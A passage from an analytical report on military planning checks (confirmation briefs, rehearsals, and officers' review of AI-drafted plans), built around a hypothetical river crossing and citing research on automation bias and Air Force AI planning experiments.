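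Every company commander had already given a backbrief, so presenting an acceptable plan evidently did not guarantee that he would act on the intent when the plan broke down. But the experiment had no comparison group without backbriefs, so we can't tell how much they helped. Some failures also had causes other than poor communication. One company commander chose a move he had too little time for, and others refused to act without more information.

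The results give a rough estimate of how well a commander recognizes a wrong answer. The answers differed substantially in 18 cases, and the battalion commanders noticed 15 of them, or 83%. If the three accidental matches also count as misunderstandings, they noticed 15 of 21, or 71%. In the three cases where they accepted a substantially different answer, they felt that the company commander was thinking along the right lines.

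Those percentages are probably too high for an ordinary confirmation brief. The battalion commanders had just answered the same question and had been asked to judge the match. In a real brief, a commander hears several subordinates in a row, often while tired, and expects to hear his own plan. The sample is also small, and the cases are not independent, since each battalion commander judged eight of them.

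The company commanders who did well tended to refer to the written intent and to recognize that they had to coordinate with neighboring units before acting. Those who did badly generally did not mention the intent. In some cases the two commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant. The Marine Corps manual similarly warns about "seize" and "secure". If a battalion commander repeats such a word exactly, the brigade commander will think they agree even if they define it differently.

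### What readback can and cannot show

Aviation and medicine use a simpler form of the confirmation brief. A pilot repeats an air traffic controller's instruction, such as a new altitude, and the controller listens for mistakes, a step called hearback. A nurse who takes a test result by telephone may read it back to the laboratory. The check works only if the mistake appears in the repetition and the person who gave the information notices it.

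Some parts of a confirmation brief are very similar to the readbacks used in cockpits and hospitals. A bridge's name, a crossing time and a radio frequency each have one correct value, which the commander knows or can look up. Detection rates from those settings would be a reasonable starting point for estimating how often the commander would catch a mistake in such items, although a brigade's order contains far more of them than a typical radio instruction.

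Air traffic control readbacks would be a poor guide to whether a commander would catch a misread intent. A controller needs the pilot to repeat an altitude exactly. But exact repetition is weak evidence that a subordinate understands the intent, because he can repeat "hold the far bank" while thinking of it as a starting line for the next attack. The commander learns more from a paraphrase, but he has to judge whether different words mean the same thing, and the battalion commanders in the experiment sometimes judged this wrongly.

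Readback also has the same blind spot as the confirmation brief. If a controller assigns the wrong altitude, the pilot's accurate repetition confirms it.

### When an agent writes the brief

The effects described here are inferences from how confirmation briefs work and from other research on language models, because the trials at the Command and General Staff College did not test agents that write these briefs.

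A confirmation brief has a short, fixed format and uses only material from the order, so an agent could write one in seconds. The battalion commander could then state the brigade's intent clearly and accurately without having thought about it.

A correct statement is less informative when an agent writes it. Suppose 80% of battalion commanders understand the intent. Those who understand it state it correctly 95% of the time, and the others do so 30% of the time by repeating phrases from the order. A brigade commander who hears a correct statement can then be about 93% confident that his subordinate understands (0.76 / 0.82). If an agent writes all the statements and gets 95% of them right regardless of who delivers them, his confidence should stay at 80%. The percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever an officer's understanding doesn't affect the quality of his statement.

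Officers could recite orders before language models existed, but they had to read them first, and an officer who stumbled gave the commander a reason to ask more questions. When a model writes a polished text for the officer, the commander loses that signal.

The statement may also differ from the battalion's plan. One agent could summarize the brigade's order correctly while another drafts a battalion plan that continues to the town. The brigade commander would then approve the summary while the plan remained wrong. He can catch the error only by looking at the plan itself, as he would in a backbrief or a Marine confirmation brief.

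The backbrief's advantage is that the battalion works through the problem again, but this largely disappears if the battalion's agent takes the 80-ton limit from the brigade's order. Giving the agent the original engineer report would be better, but if both headquarters use the same model, the battalion's agent may misread the confusing table just as the brigade's did. A different model would help somewhat, though Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer. The two staffs could then present their agreement as independent confirmation when both had made the same mistake.

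A confirmation brief could also fail at the brigade's end, because it depends on the commander knowing what he meant. If he has approved an intent statement that an agent drafted, he may have little more than its wording to compare with the subordinate's answer.

A commander can explain a mission's purpose better in conversation than in writing. At the Army's National Training Center in California, one brigade commander wrote a long intent statement that mostly told each unit how to do its job. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify a mission, he explained its purpose by saying that if the battalion got its task wrong, another unit would not be able to get through.

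Agents could also make both briefs more useful. An agent could compare every time and location in the battalion's plan with the brigade's order and annexes, which would be tedious for an officer. It would have a good chance of finding the conflict between the tanks and the smoke, but it would probably miss the wrong load limit, because both plans use the same figure.

The brigade commander could use the experiment's method to test a subordinate's understanding, asking about situations the order does not cover. He might ask the battalion commander what he would do if artillery closed the bridge at 0430, or if he had taken the far bank without a fight by 0600. An officer who has misread the intent would probably answer the second question by saying he would head for the town. The battalion commander should answer in person, without consulting an agent, and the brigade commander should write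 down his own answers beforehand so that he is less tempted to accept one that only sounds close.

These questions would not reveal the load limit either. To find it, the brigade could require each battalion to get a few critical facts from a source other than the brigade's order and name that source in its backbrief. The lead battalion might send scouts to look at the bridge, or have its engineer call the unit that wrote the original report.

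## Rehearsals

A commander hears backbriefs one unit at a time and has to work out alone how the plans fit together. In a combined arms rehearsal, the people who made those plans work through them together on a single timeline. According to *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, this rehearsal normally happens after the subordinate units have issued their own orders. By then there are several plans, and few people have seen more than one or two.

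### How a brigade rehearses

*Brigade Rehearsals*, by Barnes, Henne and Antal, sets out a 17-step procedure based on what trainers saw at the National Training Center, where brigades fight mock battles against a resident opposing force. Units there usually rehearse on a terrain model, a small copy of the area marked out on the ground with string, chalk and labeled cards. At one step per kilometer, an area of ten kilometers by six becomes ten steps by six. The brigade commander and his staff attend, along with each battalion commander and his operations and fire support officers. The rehearsal takes a proficient brigade one to two hours.

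The executive officer, who runs the staff, directs the rehearsal, using the synchronization matrix and the list of decision points as a script. He sets the clock to about an hour before the attack and moves it forward, at first in steps of 15 minutes. The intelligence officer places the enemy on the model, and the operations officer places the friendly units.

As the clock advances, each commander walks to the spot his unit would have reached and gives the orders and reports he expects to give in battle. Artillery officers say who is firing, from where, with what ammunition and for what effect. The executive officer speaks for any absent staff section and makes sure somebody covers every action in the matrix. The intelligence section acts out the enemy's most likely course of action, as the staff worked it out in the wargame.

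Once the brigade reaches its end state, the players return to the first decision point. They assume the conditions for changing the plan have arisen and play forward from there, then do the same for each later decision point.

When a conflict comes up, the players try to settle it on the spot, and a recorder from the plans section writes down the result. Each change takes effect at once as a spoken fragmentary order, which amends part of an existing order. At the end, the recorder reads the changes back and says when the written version will follow.

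The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at the center, holds more than 24 of these rehearsals a year. In an April 2025 U.S. Army article, a former squadron commander from the regiment describes a fixed speaking order for each event. In a defense, the enemy moves first, and whoever would see the move reports it. The artillery, aircraft, engineers, air defense and jammers respond in turn, and the ground commander speaks last. Officers with no part in the event stay silent. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander in the first person and then estimates both sides' losses.

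### Why a shared clock exposes mismatches

A rehearsal covers every unit's actions one moment at a time, whereas a backbrief goes through a single unit's plan from beginning to end. This difference explains most of what a rehearsal can find. An order with ten annexes has 45 pairs of annexes that might contradict each other (10 × 9 / 2). An officer reading them in sequence will notice that two times conflict only if he remembers the first when he reaches the second, perhaps an hour later. At a rehearsal, he only has to listen to what every unit is doing at a given time, such as 0500.

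In the river crossing, the commander of the lead tanks steps up to the bridge at 0500. The regiment's speaking order for an attack starts with reconnaissance, artillery and aircraft, followed by the ground commander's movement, engineer work and smoke. The artillery officer therefore has to announce, within a minute or so of the tanks' arrival, that his smoke starts at 0600. Without a set turn to report smoke, he would say nothing, because he has nothing scheduled for 0500. The conflict would then be easier to miss, because somebody would have to notice his silence.

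Nobody will mention traffic control either, because no unit has the task and it isn't in the executive officer's matrix. But in a rehearsal on a terrain model, the second battalion's commander will reach the bridge while the first battalion's commander is still standing on it. In a radio rehearsal, both commanders would report reaching the bridge, and only an alert listener would realize they were there at the same time.

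The rehearsal should also expose the battalion commander who has misread the intent, provided it continues after the far bank is secure. The town he is heading for is several miles past the river, so at one step per kilometer he would walk at least five steps beyond the far bank. But the procedure described by Barnes and colleagues stops each run when the brigade reaches its end state. If the executive officer stops the clock once the far bank is secure, the battalion commander never takes those steps. Asking each commander what he will do next would take a few minutes and would probably expose the mistake.

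The timing of the supply officers' briefing determines whether the fuel convoy comes up. Barnes and colleagues want them to brief refueling and resupply at the points in the rehearsal when these would happen. If the convoy has to appear on the model at 0200, people are prompted to ask about its route and who has confirmed it. They have less reason to ask when the supply plan is summarized at the end, because the tanks have already crossed on the model.

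### Why a false load limit can pass

A rehearsal on a terrain model won't reveal an error in the bridge's 80-ton rating, because the model bridge is only string and cards. The tank company's commander walks across it on time, and if the brigade commander asks how long the crossing will take, the answer of forty minutes comes from the executive officer's matrix. The units all agree because they planned from the same 80-ton figure.

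The rehearsal exposes the error only if someone present knows better or the real bridge is used. The scouts may have seen a weight sign, but Barnes and colleagues don't include their platoon leader in the minimum attendance list for a brigade rehearsal. He would attend one of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment's larger rehearsals, which include the leaders of specialist platoons. Barnes and colleagues also mention that a representative of the higher headquarters may want to attend. If the division sent the engineer who wrote the bridge report, he could correct the error immediately.

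The rehearsal technique also matters. The table compares the main techniques, starting with those that need the least time and equipment. *Rehearsal Types* counts map and sketch map rehearsals separately.

| Technique | What the participants do | Errors it is best placed to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Call out their actions over the real network | Radios that fail, units without the current order |
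| Map or sketch map | Move markers across a map | Two units in one place at one time |
| Terrain model | Walk through a scaled-down copy of the area | The same, as well as misunderstandings about distance and position |
| Reduced force | Leaders travel over real or similar ground | Wrong driving times, unsuitable routes |
| Full dress | The whole unit carries out its actions | Wrong estimates of what the unit can do and how fast |

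Full-dress rehearsals can improve performance as well as test it. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Decisive Action Training Environment at the National Training Center, Volume IV* (2016) includes a chapter in favor of them, with examples of units that processed fire missions faster.

But even a full-dress rehearsal would probably miss the load limit. Before an attack, a unit usually has to practice on similar ground elsewhere, and its staff draws a second set of map graphics for that ground. The brigade could mark out a lane as wide as the bridge, drive the tank company down it and learn that the crossing takes sixty minutes rather than forty, but the exercise wouldn't show how much weight the real bridge can carry.

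Replaying the decision points offers some protection against errors nobody has found. Suppose one decision point covers what the brigade will do if enemy artillery closes the bridge. The players would find that the tanks have no other way across and that nobody has asked the division for a floating bridge. If they then asked for one, the floating bridge would also help with a problem the brigade did not know it had.

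A rehearsal can miss a wrong idea of the enemy as easily as a wrong load limit, because the intelligence section replays the enemy's actions from the wargame. *Needs Emphasis*, a compilation of training-center observations from the mid-1990s, suggests that the fire support officer add surprises. For example, the enemy might turn north when the plan has him going south, or stop 500 meters from the planned target. These surprises test whether the plan can adapt, but the officer who invents them has read the same intelligence and may share its mistakes.

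Support rehearsals cover a single function, such as artillery or supply. Participants know that function well, so a supply rehearsal is a good way to find out that nobody has confirmed the fuel convoy. However, a fire support rehearsal held on its own could run through the 0600 smoke without anyone noticing a problem. *Preparation*, a set of Army lessons on fire support, recommends combining the fire support rehearsal with the maneuver commander's if possible.

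A staff could also run the rehearsal on a screen, with software moving every unit according to the stored plan. The software would never skip a line of the matrix, and it could automatically flag two columns on one bridge. But in a map rehearsal as Barnes and colleagues describe it, each player moves his own marker, so the brigade sees where he thinks he should go. If the software moves all the markers, the brigade can only compare the plan with itself. Staffs already use radio rehearsals for a more modest digital check, testing the devices that will transmit the fire missions.

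### Evidence from the National Training Center

Trainers at the center follow units through planning and battle and write up recurring problems. *Needs Emphasis* lists 17 problems with rehearsals from the first half of fiscal year 1995 to the first half of 1997. The first is that company rehearsals were too often "no more than backbriefs".

The compilation gives an "observation frequency" of 3, 2, 5, 4 and 3 for the five half-years. These figures match the number of problems listed under each half-year, though they could be mistaken for data on units. They do not show how many rehearsals the trainers watched or how many of those went badly.

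Several of the complaints concern the parts of a rehearsal where the errors in the river crossing should be discovered. Units usually ran out of rehearsal time before they reached the objective, so they never rehearsed their actions there, and a commander who planned to go beyond it would have had no occasion to say so. Units discussed supply at the end, if at all. Engineers' rehearsals with company commanders, when they took place, were poor. Fire support rehearsals mostly consisted of reading through a list of targets, and some subordinate units learned the overall plan for artillery fire only at the brigade's rehearsal.

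Rehearsals run short of time because a brigade with four decision points has to play the battle, or part of it, five times. In a two-hour rehearsal, that leaves an average of 24 minutes per run, before subtracting the introductions. The trainers also complained that units spent too long discussing every function in every phase, which happens when units try to leave nobody out. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment deals with this by choosing a few critical events in advance and having one officer describe all the friendly starting positions.

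The habit of backbriefing has lasted. In Fires Bulletin (2018), the center's senior artillery trainer recalled the usual verdict on units' efforts: "That was a pretty good back-brief, but it sure wasn't a rehearsal." As a visiting officer he had been determined to avoid that verdict, but by the end of his rotation he knew that his rehearsals were not effective. He thinks people can rehearse a plan only if they already understand it, and at the center's pace few units have time to reach that point. When they don't, he considers a backbrief the right choice, because rehearsing a plan that the participants barely understand wastes everyone's time.

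Agents might improve or worsen how well officers prepare for rehearsals. If agents help the brigade draft its order faster, the battalions get more time with it and may come better prepared. If agents also draft the battalions' plans, officers may read aloud polished documents that they have never worked through.

The most recent account, of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, is much more favorable. It calls the rehearsal the most important part of planning and preparation, and says that a detailed one can make up for many problems with a rushed order. The writer knows the method firsthand, but he is describing his old unit's practice and doesn't say how many errors it found. Unlike a visiting brigade, the regiment also fights on the same ground month after month, so its rehearsals are full of people who would know if a figure on the map were wrong.

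Barnes and colleagues make the strongest claim, that a brigade's rehearsal predicts its performance "somewhat reliably" because what the players gloss over at the model often leads to their downfall in battle. This is plausible, but they give no figures, and a well-trained brigade will tend to both rehearse and fight well. A unit can also lose after its rehearsal has caught every error in the plan, because it can still execute the plan badly. Hallmark and Crowley (1997) concluded in *Company Performance at the National Training Center* that companies planned better than they executed and were especially weak at controlling direct fire.

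Researchers have long known about the limits of the center's data. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, reported in 1986 that the Army's subjective assessments identified recurring problems but that the Army had no system for finding their causes. The Army Research Institute's *National Training Center Lessons Learned*, which summarizes a May 1986 meeting, found the data insufficient for many important research questions. Grossman (1995) similarly noted that a single brigade's visit is too small a sample for experiments at the center to produce firm numbers.

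None of this evidence gives a detection rate, because nobody counted the errors present before the rehearsals began. The center could calculate an upper limit, since a recorder already writes down the changes. Suppose he records six planning errors exposed in a rehearsal, and the trainers see four more in the battle. The rehearsal then found at most 60% of the errors (6 / 10). The true share may be lower, because an error that causes no trouble appears in neither count. A wrong load limit would go unnoticed if the exercise's controllers let every tank cross.

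### Discovery after the order is out

Planning guides recommend both holding rehearsals early and having subordinates come prepared, but these aims conflict. Turner (2002), in *Appendix J and K to Marine Corps Warfighting Publication 5-1*, proposes a fast planning method for Marine regiments and battalions. He reads the one-third rule strictly, to mean that a headquarters should finish its order, rehearsals and backbriefs in the first third of the available time.

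His own sample schedule breaks this rule. The regiment receives its mission at 1600 and attacks at 0400, so a third of its time is gone by 2000, when the confirmation brief ends. The regimental rehearsal, held by radio, runs from 0130 to 0200, leaving two of the twelve hours before the attack. It could hardly come earlier, because the battalions first have to do their own planning, briefing and rehearsing.

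If the brigade at the river kept the same proportions, its rehearsal would end at hour 60 of 72. By then the battalions would have spent a day and a half working from the order. The remaining twelve hours would be plenty of time to move the smoke from 0600 to 0500 by radio or find a platoon to direct traffic, but may be too little for the division to bring up a floating bridge. Errors from mission analysis tend to be the hardest to repair this late because they were made first and more of the plan depends on them.

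The order in which units rehearse also affects the delay. *Rehearsal Types* describes two approaches. Rehearsals can start with the brigade and work down, which is easier to schedule, or start with the smallest units and work up, so that each commander shows the brigade something his unit has already practiced. The second approach gives a tank company's leaders an early chance to question the bridge, but the brigade rehearses last.

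Sources also differ on how much a rehearsal should fix. Barnes and colleagues want the brigade to arrive at the rehearsal with a complete, wargamed plan and to wargame again only if it discovers a shortfall. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment deliberately relies on the rehearsal when it has had to rush the order. This may well work for a regiment that rehearses twice a month, but the divisions that Harrell saw skipping the wargame would be testing their plan for the first time when almost everyone is already committed to it.

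A late fix also gets less scrutiny than the original plan. If the commander decides at hour 60 to send the light vehicles first, nobody will wargame the new sequence at length or compare it with an alternative. The players can at least reset the clock to 0430 and walk through the crossing again before they leave.

### Returning a correction to the plan

Suppose the scout platoon leader does attend, and he mentions that the bridge has a posted limit of 50 tons. The commander decides to send the lighter vehicles across first and the tanks afterward over a floating bridge, which the division agrees to send. The recorder writes this down, and everyone standing around the terrain model now has a valid spoken order.

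Company commanders, the supply unit and the brigade waiting behind may all have missed the rehearsal, so the operations officer has to get the written change to them, and somebody at each command post has to act on it. The Center for Army Lessons Learned volume makes this point about reports in general. If a radio operator receives a new location and nobody puts it on the map, the effort of sending and receiving it is wasted. The volume suggests asking who else needs to know and sending important news by several routes, such as radio, chat and a symbol on the shared digital map.

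A correction may also start at a battalion's rehearsal. *Rehearsal Types* recommends that the commander attend the rehearsal of the unit with the main task, while his operations officer and senior sergeant go to the others. They have the authority to adjust the plan there and can take unresolved problems back to the command post. The arrangement is sensible, but two battalions can receive different changes on the same afternoon, and somebody then has to reconcile them.

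If an agent helped to draft the order, its stored files need correcting as well. The new load limit affects at least eight products:

| Product | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Stored mission analysis | The limit becomes 50 tons, with a visible note that 80 was wrong |
| Synchronization matrix | Light vehicles cross first and the tanks later |
| Movement table | A new order of march and new crossing times |
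| Fires annex | Smoke for both crossings |
| Engineer annex | A site and a building crew for the floating bridge |
| Supply annex | Fuel for tanks that have to wait |
| Lead battalion's order and its agent's files | Tanks no longer lead |
| Following brigade's plan | A later passage through the bridgehead |

If the staff has a 90% chance of correcting each of eight products properly, and the chances are independent, it will get all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9^8). Even at 98%, it would leave at least one wrong about one time in seven.

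The stored mission analysis deserves the most attention because an agent can regenerate the other documents from it. Suppose the file still lists 80 tons at hour 66, when the division delays the attack by an hour. A second agent redrafts the movement table from the file and puts the tanks back at the head of the column. The battalions now have a spoken order from the rehearsal and a newer written order that contradicts it, and many officers would follow the newer one.

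A human staff can make the same mistake by copying from an old slide, although the officer who copies it may have attended the rehearsal and heard the scout. The second agent has only its files and instructions. Someone therefore has to check the number in the stored entry, then have the agent produce a new movement table and check where the tanks are. This takes a few minutes, and the recorder is the natural person to do it because he has the list of changes.

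## How well people catch errors in machine-made plans

Every checkpoint depends on people noticing errors and acting on them. The scout platoon leader has to mention the bridge's posted limit, and the brigade commander has to believe him rather than the written order. When a machine has drafted the order, officers may trust it too much or distrust it even when it is right, and researchers have found evidence of both.

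*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game set in the Pacific that officers on a course for theater army staffs played at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team had Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI that ran on the language model GPT-4o. The organizers discouraged its use at first, but as soon as they permitted it, the team asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to realize this. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

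Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. It concerns one team and one remark, and nobody gave a similar team the same flawed plan from a human planner. Officers also stick with bad plans written by colleagues, so the game cannot show how much it mattered that a machine wrote this one.

### Missing, deferring and anchoring

The War College team failed in three ways, which need different remedies.

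| Failure | At the War College | At the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Missing: nobody sees the error | The team works for thirty minutes on a plan that exceeds its resources | The engineer reads "80 tons" in the draft and moves on |
| Deferring: somebody sees the error but accepts the machine's answer | "The machine said it was okay" | The engineer remembers 50 tons but assumes the agent had a newer report |
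| Anchoring: the machine's proposal limits the answers people consider | The team keeps building on the tool's first plan | The staff doubts the forty-minute crossing time and changes it to fifty, though a fresh calculation would give sixty |

Researchers usually use "automation bias" to cover both missing a machine's error and deferring to a machine that is wrong. Deferring is easier to measure, because an experimenter can record a person changing a right answer to a wrong one.

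People and machines can also miss the same thing. In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training used the same tool to write policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor the tool mentioned Taiwan. The facilitator noticed the omission because earlier classes had usually discussed it.

### Experiments on military judgment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. In the other rounds, they got no advice and their first answer was final.

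Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points, and making the task harder raised it by about three and a half.

These figures measure reliance on advice, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%, so many of them lost little by following advice.

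In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

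Those percentages understate the risk because they include trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This number is hard to interpret. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the 45% probably includes many trials in which the advice agreed with a correct first answer and the cadet had nothing to change.

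Every participant in both experiments answered before seeing the advice. A staff that starts from an agent's draft has no answer of its own to defend, so it may well defer more often than the cadets did. The experiments also could not measure how often people miss errors, because participants could correct an answer only after seeing a recommendation.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution highlighted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, tested a replica of an AI system used for choosing targets on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of distrust, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. The Australian Army Research Centre similarly reports that people in realistic simulations did not necessarily give any weight to an AI tool's data.

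Both studies concerned the use of lethal force, where an officer knows he might kill civilians and so has a strong reason to question the machine. An engineer reading a load limit in a table of sixty facts has no similar warning that the decision is grave.

Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defense missiles killed three people, partly because an automated aid made an error and the organization relied on automatic settings by default. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification.

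### When people review a draft

Medical studies come closer to a staff officer's work, because the participants are experts and the AI has produced something for them to judge. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate in front of them. Their overall performance improved, but they also showed a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that wrong AI advice overturned an estimate the expert had previously got right. Studies in other medical fields have reported rates of 6% to 11%.

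The AI's estimate also influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates did. Researchers often measure this pull with the weight of advice:

ω = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer. Suppose the engineer calculates a crossing time of sixty minutes, the agent proposes forty, and he settles on fifty. The weight is (50 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 0.5.

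A weight of 0.5 can be reasonable if the two estimates are independent and equally good, but it makes no sense for a value that somebody can look up. For example, averaging limits of 50 and 80 tons gives 65 tons, which isn't the limit in any document.

Reviewers do much worse when they have to find the errors themselves. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and roughly the same share of the omissions.

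This is compatible with the low rates of automation bias in the other experiments. A pathologist whose own estimate differs from the AI's knows that at least one of them is wrong, but a physician reading a fluent message gets no such warning. Most officers who review an agent's plan don't get one either, so a low rate of deferring to the AI is weak evidence of how many errors they would find.

If officers found 30% of the errors visible at each check, four independent checks would still miss 24% of them (0.7^4). At the 60% assumed in the earlier illustration, they would miss 2.6%. The 30% rate comes from physicians doing a different task, but no comparable count exists for military plans.

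Officers may do better than this because they have a stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew or cared little about. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Some of the nine also tested such experts, but the effect they found was much weaker.

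Officers' expertise does not help them catch errors if they use AI mainly where they are not experts. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College were more likely to use a language model outside their specialty. One artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. He would probably notice a wrong range for a howitzer sooner than a wrong rate of fuel consumption.

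People may also leave errors in place because fixing them takes work. In a randomized experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If an engineer objects to the 80-ton limit, his colleagues may have to spend a night working on a new course of action (COA), so he has a reason to hope that the agent was right.

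### When the tool plans better than the reviewer

The best evidence for relying on machines comes from the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In three sprints in 2025, software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools with military personnel in simulated combat.

After the first sprint, the officer in charge said machine errors were "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The second sprint was about choosing aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* again describes the tools' accuracy as on par with people's.

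Major General Robert Claude was more critical, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the tools' courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor despite cloudy weather. A reviewer would have to check the forecast to notice that error.

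In the third sprint, 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable, compared with 48% of those that people wrote, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley.

| Sprint | People | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | Three COAs in about 16 minutes | Ten COAs in about eight seconds, not all viable |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of COAs viable | Under one minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

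Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately gave participants little time and unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, but the company behind the best tool had converted all of it for use in its software. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

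The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. The Air Force has not published the other tools' rates or explained who judged viability or whether the judges knew which COAs came from machines. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the latest sprint but gives no viability or error rates.

Ohlund's team treats producing courses of action as one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. Even if a tool performed each step correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 13 right only 67% of the time (0.97^13).

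Still, some tools will probably become better planners than the officers who review their plans, at least on certain tasks, and review can then make plans worse. Suppose an officer reviews 100 courses of action (COAs) and rejects 60% of the unworkable ones and 10% of the workable ones. He replaces each rejected COA with his own, which is workable 48% of the time, as in DASH-3.

| Result of the review | Tool with 70% workable COAs | Tool with 97% workable COAs |
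|---|---|---|
| Unworkable COAs he rejects | 18 of 30 | 1.8 of 3 |
| Workable COAs he rejects | 7 of 70 | 9.7 of 97 |
| Share of his rejections that are correct | 72% | 16% |
| Workable COAs after the review | 75 | 93 |

The officer improves the weaker tool's results but worsens the stronger tool's. He would improve the stronger tool's results only if he rejected fewer than 2% of its workable courses of action.

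The harm comes from replacing the tool's plan with his own judgment. If he instead checks each objection against the original evidence, a mistaken objection takes some of his time but leaves a good plan unchanged. If that evidence always settled the question and he could repair the faults it confirmed, about 99 of the stronger tool's 100 courses of action would end up workable.

A reviewer who is a weaker planner than the tool can still have information it lacks. For example, an officer who knows that clouds are coming can correct the choice of an infrared weapon even if he couldn't write a better strike plan. The DASH-3 figures do not cover this case well because the simulation did not fully include weather and the organizers added its effects by hand.

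### Whether rare errors are harder to notice

A reliable tool gives its users less reason to check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

An officer who reviews ten COAs a week would see about three unworkable ones a week if the tool is right 70% of the time. If the tool is right 97% of the time, he would see an unworkable COA about once every three weeks, or less often if he misses some. He could check carefully for a month, find nothing and reasonably decide to spend his time on something else.

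The stronger tool may still produce better results, even if the officer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose 30 of every 100 COAs from the weaker tool are unworkable, compared with three of every 100 from the stronger one. If he detects 60% of the weaker tool's unworkable COAs and 20% of the stronger tool's, 12 get past him with the weaker tool and 2.4 with the stronger one. Even if he stopped reading the stronger tool's COAs, only three unworkable ones would get past him.

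However, his approval now adds very little, because his review lowers the chance that the course of action is unworkable only from 3% to 2.4%. A battalion staff may still treat the signed plan as verified. The brigade would be safer if the order listed the facts he had checked against the original documents.

These calculations treat all errors as equally serious. A tool that makes one error in a hundred plans could be worse than one that makes ten, if the single error sends 70-ton tanks onto a bridge rated for 50 tons.

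### When drafting takes seconds

In DASH-2, the tools wrote courses of action (COAs) about 400 times as fast as people did, but the advantage shrinks once somebody has to check the result. If each COA needed a two-minute check, people would take 22 minutes to write and check their three COAs. The tools' ten COAs would take a little over 20 minutes, almost all of it for checking, so using the tools would be less than four times as fast per COA.

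An officer cannot review every plan when the numbers are larger. The U.S. Air Force reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to read one company's output. Software would have to sort the solutions first, and the officer would see only those that ranked highest. If the sorting program used the same wrong load limit as the planner, plans that relied on the bridge could fill the top of the list.

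Officers do a good deal of unplanned checking when they draft or wargame a plan slowly. An officer who copies a figure from the bridge table in a report, for example, has to look at the table. When an agent does the drafting, nobody has to open the report. The Command and General Staff College's trial of such agents listed no time for checking.

The War College players took thirty minutes to see that their plan required more resources than they had. A staff that used a similar tool to issue an order within ten minutes might not notice the same problem until its battalions had begun to move.

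Evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave experts limited time for half of the images. Under time pressure, the experts did not abandon correct estimates for wrong advice more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger mistakes. Earlier research they cite found that time pressure increased reliance in some tasks and reduced it in others. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes older work on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had many demands on their attention.

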